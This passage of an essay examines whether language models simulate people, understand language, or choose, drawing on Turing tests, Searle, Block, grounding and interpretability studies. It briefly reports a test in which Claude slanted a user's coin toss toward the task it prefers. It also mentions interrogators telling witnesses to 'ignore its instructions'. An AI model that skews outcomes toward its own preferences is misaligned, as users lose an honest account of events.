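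Two observations bear on which of these pictures is right. In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose Claude's task. Heads meant a task Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant one it strongly disfavours. When the network continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results close to equal odds. A post-trained network is therefore not a neutral predictor, even when it writes text other than the Assistant's. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. If the network were an alien with plans of its own, those plans should have had more effect on what it wrote. Marks and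 colleagues think that such observations do little to decide between the pictures, and most of the pictures can explain both. Anyone who says that a model chose something still has to specify which of these entities chose it.

### Five standards for a facsimile

A character can be vivid without being faithful to anyone. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) took 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents and trained a classifier to tell which of 43 assigned personas had written each one. It was right 32.6 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent by chance. So the agents did express their personas, but a classifier would do even better with caricatures. To ask whether a model is faithful to a person, one needs a standard, and there are at least five, in rising order of ambition:

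1. Its answers have the same spread as those of a population.
2. It gives the answers that one person is on record as giving.
3. It gives the answers that this person would give in new situations.
4. It reaches them by the same inner process.
5. It is the same subject, the very person.

Suppose Ruth Keller's father Otto, who ran the bakery before her, died four years ago. She pays a company to build a model of him from his letters, emails and voice messages.

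If 70 per cent of retired tradesmen in the region oppose closing high streets to cars, a model that answers "no" to the proposal 70 per cent of the time matches the spread of opinion in that group. The company can achieve this without reading any of the letters, and could sell the same model to every other tradesman's family.

To match the record, the model has to repeat what Otto wrote about supermarket bread in 2009, which a program that searches his letters can also do. The record may also contradict itself. If Otto wanted the street closed on Saturdays in 1998 and hated the idea in 2015, somebody has to decide whether the model should simulate him as he was in 1998 or in 2015.

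New situations are harder, and a copy counts as a facsimile only if it can handle them. Nobody proposed the ban in Otto's lifetime, so nobody can check the model's answer about it. For subjects he did write about, the company can run a fair test by withholding some of his letters and seeing whether the model predicts them. Ruth's feeling that he would have put it just like that is weaker evidence, since fluent text in her father's style will usually contain things he might have said. The test shouldn't require perfect agreement, because Otto wouldn't have answered every small question the same way twice. The right comparison is with how often he would have agreed with himself.

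Suppose the model says "no" to the ban, as Otto would have. Otto's reason would have been that roadworks nearly bankrupted him in 1974, but the model may say it because retired tradesmen usually do. The company can remove every letter that mentions the roadworks and ask again. If the model still says "no", those letters weren't needed for the answer. A different answer would show that they matter, though perhaps not in the way a memory matters to a man who lived through the event. "The same process" is also vague unless somebody specifies the level of detail, because two people can share their reasons without sharing the steps of their thinking, let alone the activity of their nerve cells.

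Unlike the others, the last standard requires what philosophers call numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, rather than qualitative identity, which is exact similarity. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If somebody paints one of them red, it no longer looks like the other, but it is the same ball as before. The company can run its model on Ruth's phone and on her brother's at the same time. The two conversations soon differ, and the two simulations can't both be one man. Otto is like the Château Latour in Dennett's example, in that even a flawless imitation would not be the real thing.

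Meeting a higher standard doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. After a stroke, Otto would have been the same subject with a different way of thinking. A perfect copy of Otto could no more stand in for a poll of retired tradesmen than Keller could for a poll of her town. But a company that copied every retired tradesman perfectly would reproduce the spread of their answers without further work.

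### Predicting drunks without drinking

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a model wouldn't have to think as Otto did to answer as he would in new situations. Its page *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* uses the example of an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. She can become very good at this without getting drunk. If she got drunk, she would start to confuse one drunk with another and predict less accurately, so training for accuracy would push her away from drunkenness.

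People predict anger partly by letting themselves feel a little of it. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* explains that this works because people share the same basic brain structure and can use their own brain as a template. A network starts with no such template. Good prediction under uncertainty also tends to involve considering several possibilities at once, which no single angry person does. The page concludes that humanlike output is not by itself a reason to expect humanlike mental states, though it doesn't claim that machines can never have them.

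The reply is that a good enough predictor may have to rebuild whatever produced the text. *Simulators* points out that the prediction penalty is lowest for the rule that generated the data, so training pushes a network towards that rule. Marks and colleagues give the example of continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28. A network could memorise all 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a network that multiplied those reliably would have to contain some procedure for multiplying. Similarly, to continue a story in which David writes Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Where people's mistakes are regular, even modelling the faulty process, such as a pupil's habit of forgetting to carry, improves prediction.

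This reply is persuasive, but only about the structure that shows in text. A calculator and a pupil can get the same answer to every multiplication by different steps. janus concedes that a page or two of text leaves most of the process behind it undetermined, and that several rules may fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. janus also says that convincing virtual people don't require the emulation of a brain. A model that predicts Otto's letters well probably represents his grudge about the roadworks, which runs through them, but the letters contain little about how his back felt at five in the morning.

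The two sides also rely on different examples. One uses multiplication, since a person or machine that carries out the right steps on the right numbers is multiplying, and the other uses drunkenness, which a system can represent accurately without being drunk. The argument from prediction doesn't show which of these wanting and choosing resemble, so it doesn't settle Searle's question.

### The words "digital twin"

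Companies already sell models of dead relatives, and many call them digital twins. One company, Eternos, advertises that a customer's "essence lives on in perpetuity". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that the name misleads people and should be dropped.

Engineers use "digital twin" to mean a virtual representation of a physical system, continuously updated with data from that system. A car's dashboard display qualifies, but a precise, static three-dimensional model doesn't. By that definition, no model of Otto could be a digital twin, because he no longer produces data.

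Annoni and colleagues consider three looser readings of what it means to simulate a person. The behaviourist reading requires only output that people who know the person can't reliably tell from the person's own. The representational reading also requires access to the information that made up the person's life, and one coherent character at work, at home and among friends. The phenomenal reading further requires conscious experience like the person's. They conclude that current systems fail all three.

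Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment on Dennett as evidence against the behaviourist reading. Researchers put ten philosophical questions to him and to a model trained further on his writings, collecting four answers to each from the model. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell which answers were his. Annoni and colleagues add that personal data are always incomplete, that models invent things, and that a trained model stays fixed while people change. To argue against the representational reading, they imagine a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit that says he enjoyed photography, basing its answer on the fact that many people like him do. The answer is correct, but a copy of Parfit should base it on his trips to Venice.

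The case against the more demanding readings is good, and it refutes the advertising. The case against the behaviourist reading is weaker, since one experiment with one philosopher can't show what current systems achieve in general, and an occasional invention doesn't rule out close similarity overall. One could also object that it's odd to expect consciousness from the digital twin of a person when nobody expects the digital twin of a turbine to get hot. Annoni and colleagues answer that a grieving daughter may well confuse the model with her father, whereas no engineer confuses the model with the turbine.

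Going by Annoni and colleagues' account, people who use the term mostly want less from it. Brian Earp and co-authors propose a "psychological twin" that would predict which treatment a patient would want when the patient can no longer decide. It would need to be right only about medical choices. Cristina Voinea and co-authors distinguish twins built for one task from twins built for a relationship, and don't expect a single coherent agent across all of life. Annoni and colleagues object that this reduces a person to a collection of outputs. That is a fair objection to a model of Otto, but it hardly matters for a tool that predicts treatment choices. Iglesias and co-authors want more, and ask whether a twin might extend a person's identity after death. The critics' objection to the word "twin" is right in this case, because twins are two different people.

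Voinea and co-authors also dislike "twin", but for the opposite reason. A twin is a different individual, and these systems are meant to simulate one specific person, so they suggest "AI Simulated Mind". Annoni and colleagues think that name would lead people to expect even more than "twin" does. They find "role-playing system", after Shanahan, or "linguistic pattern engine" more promising, but don't settle on a name. As evidence that names matter, they cite an experiment in which people who read about crime as a virus favoured social reform, while those who read about it as a predator favoured tougher enforcement. They cite no such experiment on names for personalised models and call for one, so it is still a guess that Ruth Keller would trust a "role-playing system" less than a "digital twin".

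## The view that handling symbols is not understanding

If a model of Otto Keller convinced his daughter, we still would not know whether anything in it understood her. According to one tradition, if nobody can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, there is nothing more to ask for. John Searle and others reject this, holding that a machine can handle words by rule, however skilfully, without understanding any of them.

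### Turing's game

The tradition goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, whose *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts from the question of whether machines can think. Turing replaces the question with a game, because answering it by studying how people use the words would make it a matter for an opinion poll. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. A machine then takes the man's part.

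*Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator now goes wrong as often as before. His well-known figures come from a separate prediction, which *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) quotes. He thought that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A program that fooled people 30 per cent of the time would fulfil the prediction but might still not meet the criterion.

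Most modern tests drop the man and the woman. A person and a machine each claim to be the person, and the machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing. In some versions the interrogator talks to only one witness, either the person or the machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of 855 games when it used one particular prompt. But in a game with a single witness, an interrogator who calls everybody human gives every machine a perfect score.

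Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, avoided this by having each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, then say which was the person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Some models received little more than background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

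| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a second version with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, but its successor, GPT-5, also reached at least 50 per cent.

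GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games, but it would have won only about half if interrogators had been unable to distinguish it from the human witnesses. They picked up on a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The most common reasons they gave concerned style, such as a typo. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few people tried this. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

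Judges in Finland also misread style. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant in Finnish. The researchers expected the model to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judgements that relied on language, especially on colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Thirty-six games are too few to establish that the model is indistinguishable from a person. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), the judges scored 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.33. Still, the model had written its own role prompt from a description of the experiment, which counts against Bergen's suggestion that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

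All these passes are in typed text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse aloud, and people judged none of them human more than 38 per cent of the time. They judged human speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that three-party tests of text models have given opposing results, and that none of the tests it reviewed followed Turing's original instructions.

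A pass also reveals nothing about variety, since a model could win every game by playing the same shy, slangy young person.

### Aunt Bertha on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that a machine could have a perfect record in Turing's game and still lack intelligence, by which he means thought or reason. Because human judges can be gullible or prejudiced, he removes them from the test and asks only whether a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

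A large team lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth.

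This machine can answer anything for an hour, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He doesn't require the processing to resemble ours, and would call Martians intelligent even if they reasoned by quite different steps. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, reveals that it isn't intelligent. If so, nobody would need to look inside it to tell.

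### Ten to the power 470

Block considers the objection that his machine is too big to exist. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

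For language models the practical question matters more, because people do suspect that existing systems only look things up. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and conversations of 100 tokens, which is a few sentences of chat. Since 50,000 is about 10^4.7, the number of possible conversations is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most of these are gibberish. But if only ten of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. No trained model can therefore be a table of whole conversations. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, and its training text contains only about 1.5 × 10¹³ passages of 100 tokens.

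So not every reply from a model can be somebody's stored reply. A sensible answer to a new question has to come from a procedure that works on parts and combines them. The count doesn't show how good that procedure is. Models do memorise some passages word for word, and Block suggests a hybrid that adds ELIZA-style tricks to a fairly small stock of stored conversations, which might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. He also imagines a machine with no table, which predicts what you would type by computing the path of every particle in your body. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. In his view, intelligence needs a certain richness of processing, though he admits he can't say much about what that richness is.

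Models learn their rules, and this matters a good deal to Block's argument. He objects to the table because people thought of every reply in advance. He says this objection doesn't rule out every machine that people build, because a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, as ours is our own even if we owe it to our parents' efforts. Nobody thought in advance of a model's answer about delivery robots on the high street. Block's argument therefore counts against a language model only if the procedure it has learned is poor in the way that matters for intelligence.

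### The man in the room

Searle's argument is more ambitious because it concerns every program, however rich. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) accepts what he calls weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He argues against strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although that isn't in the story.

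Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out when certain other shapes come in. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions and the shapes he returns answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they are about hamburgers. The argument can be set out in four steps:

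1. The man does everything that a computer would do in running the program.
2. His answers are indistinguishable from those of a Chinese speaker.
3. He understands no Chinese.
4. So running the right program and giving the right answers is not enough for understanding, and a computer that has only the program doesn't understand either.

Searle later restated this in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". The first axiom is that programs are purely formal, meaning that they work on symbols by their shapes alone. The second is that minds have contents, so that a thought is about something. The third is that formal operations by themselves are not enough for content. Searle concludes that a program by itself is not enough for a mind. Nearly all the disagreement is about the third axiom, for which Searle offers the room as evidence.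 He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines and allows that people might build an artificial brain, but he claims that nothing thinks just because it runs a certain program.

Schank's group wrote its rules by hand, while a language model's rules come from training. In the first step, the rulebook becomes a list of 405 billion numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding. Each token takes about two operations per number, so at one operation a second the man would need about 26,000 years to produce one token. The first step still holds in principle, but we are certain of the third because we picture a man looking up shapes in a book, which is a poor guide to a calculation of this size.

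Suppose the man in the room also does the training. For each token of Chinese text, he works out the penalty and adjusts the numbers slightly. This is more arithmetic on shapes that mean nothing to him, and he finishes knowing no more Chinese than when he started. Training is itself a program, so if Searle's argument is sound, it covers learned rules as well as written ones. Learning does cause trouble for another of Searle's claims, that whatever intentionality (the property of being about something) computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. A programmer who writes a rule means something by it, but nobody wrote a trained model's rules, so defenders of Searle have to look for the meanings in the people who wrote the training text or who read the output.

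### Systems, robots and water pipes

One of the six replies Searle discusses, the systems reply, is that the man is only a part, like a single region of a brain, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. His opponents could respond that his head now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another. He argues that the only reason to think it understands is that it passes Turing's test, and whether that test is good enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands.

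Searle's answer assumes too quickly that if the man doesn't understand, neither does the process he carries out. Suppose the rules encode a strong chess program. The man doesn't know he is playing chess, yet his moves are good, and no one would call the chess fake. A process can therefore have an ability that the person carrying it out lacks. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like chess or like drunkenness, which the actress in the bar can predict without being drunk. Language models also differ from Searle's rule book because their rules are learned. "One squiggle follows another" is a fair description of a book that matches shapes, but researchers have to find out what happens between a trained network's input and its output.

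In the robot reply, the computer has a body with a camera and arms, so it deals with real hamburgers. Searle observes that anyone who gives this reply concedes his point that symbols alone are not enough. Then he puts the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands nothing new. If the robot had learned its rules by handling hamburgers, its symbols would have a history of contact with the things they stand for. Someone who thinks such a history gives words their meaning won't accept that the man's ignorance settles whether the robot understands.

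In the brain-simulator reply, the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the program with water pipes whose connections correspond to synapses. The man turns the valves, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of firing and lack the brain's power to cause mental states. The simulation also copies the effects of the speaker's learning on the synapses, but this does not change Searle's conclusion.

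This is the weakest of the three answers. Searle assumes that something about neurons beyond their pattern of activity produces understanding, but he doesn't say what it is and calls the matter empirical. In a commentary published with Searle's paper, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that each did exactly what the old cell did. On Searle's view, the person would keep talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this, but then no one could detect the loss from the person's behaviour.

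Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance starts from the opposite judgement. Other critics ask how Searle knows that other people understand anything, since he has only their behaviour to go on. He replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out. That reply is legitimate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular machine understands. The last objection is that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal powers are needed. Searle doesn't dispute this, but such a machine would no longer think merely by running a program.

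### Dictionaries and an octopus

Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle that symbols can't get meaning from other symbols alone, but treated this as a problem that engineers might solve. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese symbols. Someone who already speaks another language could decipher the dictionary, as codebreakers do, because their own words already connect to things, but a machine that starts with only symbols has no such connections to draw on.

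Harnad's solution is to connect a few basic symbols to the world through the senses. A system would learn to detect, by sight or touch, the features that horses share and the features that stripes share. The words "horse" and "stripes" would name what it detects. "Zebra" could then be defined as a horse with stripes, and the system could recognise the first zebra it encountered. So Harnad, unlike Searle, counts learning in a machine's favour, provided that the machine learns from things as well as from words. Ruth Keller's word "flour" is grounded in sacks and dough, while a text-only model connects it to other words, such as "bread", "mill" and "wheat".

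Philosophers who think that reference depends on history doubt that each speaker needs contact with the thing a word refers to. Most people who talk about Aristotle have never met him. They can refer to him because their use of the name goes back, through other speakers, to someone who had met him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words might refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. But a parrot's words have a similar history, so the suggestion needs an account of what else a speaker must do for its words to refer.

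Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) made a version of this argument specifically about language models. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn this relation, because text contains only the expressions.

In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at detecting patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can get by with the sort of praise that usually follows news of an invention.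 Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and the patterns it has learned don't help it answer.

Bender and Koller gave a prompt of this kind to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got unhelpful text. The bear example was meant to illustrate a claim about definitions, which doesn't depend on any particular failure. Current models give sensible advice about bears, and many readers take this as a refutation, but it would be one only if the failure was meant as a prediction about every model trained on text. The octopus had overheard two people chatting, while a current model has trained on a large share of what anyone has written about bears, so its good advice may show only that somebody had written down the answer.

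Evidence is mixed on when a model's lack of human experience shows in its answers. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier imitation game among rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and training discipline. Interrogators in San Diego, however, gained little by asking about human experiences. The climbers could presumably tell what was missing because they had felt fear on a rock face themselves, and their questions went beyond what people usually write about it.

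### Boards and maps inside networks

Researchers who look inside networks have given the most direct reply to Bender and Koller. In several cases, they have found that a network trained on text contains something that corresponds to the situations the text describes, which should not happen if text contains only expressions.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to continue games with legal moves almost every time. They then trained a probe, a small separate program used to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. The probe identified which squares were empty and which colour occupied the others.

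A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also intervened. Partway through a game, they changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so memorized games couldn't explain the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's code was simpler than it had seemed, because it marked discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

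Ordinary language models also contain traces of the places and dates they describe. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) fed place names to Llama 2 models and found that a simple formula could recover approximate latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. The same method recovered dates for historical figures and works of art. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large assistant uses such information. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered Austin, and features that stood for Texas were active along the way. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became Sacramento. So the model went from the city to the state and then to its capital, instead of retrieving a stored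 link between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The models inside these networks can be much worse than the output suggests. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Its routes were almost always valid, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers forced detours.

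These results weaken one part of Bender and Koller's case. Lists of Othello moves contain enough information to recover the board, so text can convey the structure of what it is about. But that structure doesn't determine which things in the world the text is about. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the rules and the opening position unchanged, so the move records can't show which corner of a real board the first square is. Likewise, the octopus might work out that bears chase people and sticks can be sharpened without being able to recognise a bear or a stick.

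Searle has even less reason to concede. The features for Texas are numbers, and the man in the room could calculate them and swap them for others without learning that they concerned American states. But Searle can no longer say that the system contains nothing between input and output but one squiggle after another. The experiments begin to describe understanding if his opponents are right that it belongs to the process, and something well organised that only resembles understanding if he is right.

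### Pictures and tools

Many current models also accept pictures. A program divides each picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the network processes together with the text. Training on captioned pictures then links the word "zebra" to patterns that recur in photographs of zebras. This is close to the detectors Harnad asked for, and it means the model no longer has only words defined by other words, as in his dictionary example. But he also wanted a system that could act on things, and photographs show only what people chose to photograph.

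Tools give a model some of the grounding that text alone lacks. A model can call a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, by writing a command, and it receives the result as further input. If its code crashes, the error message gives it information about the world that no author had written down beforehand. Bender and Koller accept that a learner has partial grounding as well as text when its training data pair pieces of code with tests of what the code should do, as long as it can interpret the tests. A model that runs its own code and learns from the outcome has rather more grounding than that.

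A language model may need little contact with the world to ground words whose relations it has already learned from text. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired positions in a small grid with words such as "left". GPT-3 could then often apply other direction words correctly. If a model has already learned how the words relate to each other, a few examples can settle how all of them fit the grid.

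Searle would see nothing new in images and tools, because patches of a photograph and error messages reach the man in the room as more symbols, just as the camera's signals did in his answer to the robot reply. Images and tools therefore help answer the argument that language models lack a connection to things, but not Searle's argument that no program could use such a connection to understand.

### What more text could change

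More training text will probably make models harder to tell from people in Turing's game, and the Finnish result suggests that even a language with relatively little text may already have enough for a model to pass. The pass rate also depends on the judges. If they learn to distrust typos and slang, the same model could start to lose.

No conceivable amount of text would turn a model into Block's table. Training on a million times as much text as Llama 3.1 had would raise the number of 100-token passages from about 10¹³ to about 10¹⁹, but the table needs up to 10⁴⁷⁰. More text could change the balance between memorised fragments and general procedures. Block's argument makes this balance important, and interventions like those used on the Othello model can measure it.

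For Searle, the amount of data is irrelevant, because more data only gives the man in the Chinese room different numbers to multiply, and he still understands no Chinese. More text likewise only makes Harnad's dictionary thicker. On Harnad's argument, though, photographs, sensor readings and the results of a model's own actions are a different kind of data, which could help connect words to what they refer to.

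The octopus gains most from hearing more conversations. If it taps a million cables, it will overhear people being chased by bears, people sharpening sticks, and people explaining both to children. The emergencies it can't handle will become rarer and may in practice disappear. People who judge understanding by how well someone copes with new situations will then say that the octopus now understands. Bender and Koller would have to reply that it always gives the right advice about bears without knowing what a bear is.

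## The view that a system best explained as choosing does choose

People who credit the octopus with understanding because it copes well apply a standard that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended for minds in general. He held that whether a thing has beliefs and goals depends on how well we can predict it by assuming it has them. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) turns this idea into a test for free will and argues that an AI system could pass it. The philosopher Frank Martela thinks some systems already pass it.

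### Three ways to predict a thing

Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you use its materials and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its maker intended, so you expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, you ask what it believes and wants and expect it to act accordingly. If Ruth Keller hears that the council will vote on the car ban tonight, you can predict that she will go to the town hall, though nobody could calculate that from her nerve cells.

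For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an agent by definition, and there is no further fact to discover. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He keeps the test but treats success as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but isn't what makes them able to. He compares agency to gravity, which physicists accept as real because assuming it explains so much.

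The difference matters for Block's machine, which converses by looking up what Aunt Bertha would say. The easiest way to predict its replies is to consider what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, so the machine is an agent if Dennett's definition is taken literally. List can say that the successful predictions were good evidence of agency but stopped being so once someone opened the machine and found the lookup table.

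### List's three conditions

On List's account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take;
- causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Judges make a similar distinction when they hold someone responsible for a planned crime but not for harm done while sleepwalking. They don't ask whether the criminal could break the laws of nature or chose his own character. Sceptics such as Robert Sapolsky say that nobody ever has free will. List replies that economics, history and the law would then have to stop explaining people's actions as choices. His reply shows how much we would have to give up if we accepted the sceptics' view, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

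The test of the first condition in an AI system is whether beliefs and desires explain its behaviour better than its code alone does. A belief here is a representation of how things are, and a desire is either a representation of how they should be or a ranking of possible outcomes.

A system that meets the first condition generally meets the second too. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could have picked any of several parties, compared them and chose one. Engineers who ask why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping also assume that it had two options. List concludes that whoever explains a system as an agent has already assumed that it has alternatives. If every agent meets the second condition, whether an agent has free choice depends mostly on the other two.

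Dennett sometimes dropped the requirement that a free choice have alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thought Luther acted freely even if this was literally true. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

For causal control, List uses the example of voting in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" is what he calls a difference-making cause of his arm going up if two statements are true:

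1. If he didn't have the intention, he wouldn't raise his arm.
2. If he had the intention in other similar circumstances, he would raise it.

The exact state of his neurons fails the first of these. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, that state would have been different, but he would still have raised his arm to vote "yes". So the intention explains the movement better than the neurons do, although the neurons carry it out.

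Suppose a delivery robot avoids the high street because its map marks the street as closed. If the robot takes the street once the map is corrected, and avoids it on other days when the street is marked closed again, then its representation of the street controls its route. Researchers did a similar check on Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and its answer changed to match. A full check would have to test representations of goals and intentions in the same way.

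### Fixed circuits and open options

Each state of a computer's circuits normally leads to exactly one next state. Compatibilists don't think this rules out free will, and List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Many compatibilists say that an action is free if it comes from the agent's own reasons, even if nothing else could have happened. List can't use that answer, because he thinks free will requires alternative possibilities.

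He argues instead that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the delivery robot wants to get a parcel across town and believes that Mill Lane and the high street are both open. Its circuits could be in any of four states consistent with this, A, B, C or D. A and B lead by fixed rules to Mill Lane, and C and D to the high street. Only Mill Lane is possible given that the circuits are in state B, but both routes are possible given only what the robot believes and wants. List holds that the second kind of possibility is what matters for free will, because agents and options appear only at the level of beliefs and wants.

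But almost any rough description is compatible with more than one outcome. "A coin is spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, and nobody thinks the coin chooses. List would agree, because the coin isn't best explained as an agent. His argument about levels therefore removes an objection to free will in machines but gives no evidence that machines have it.

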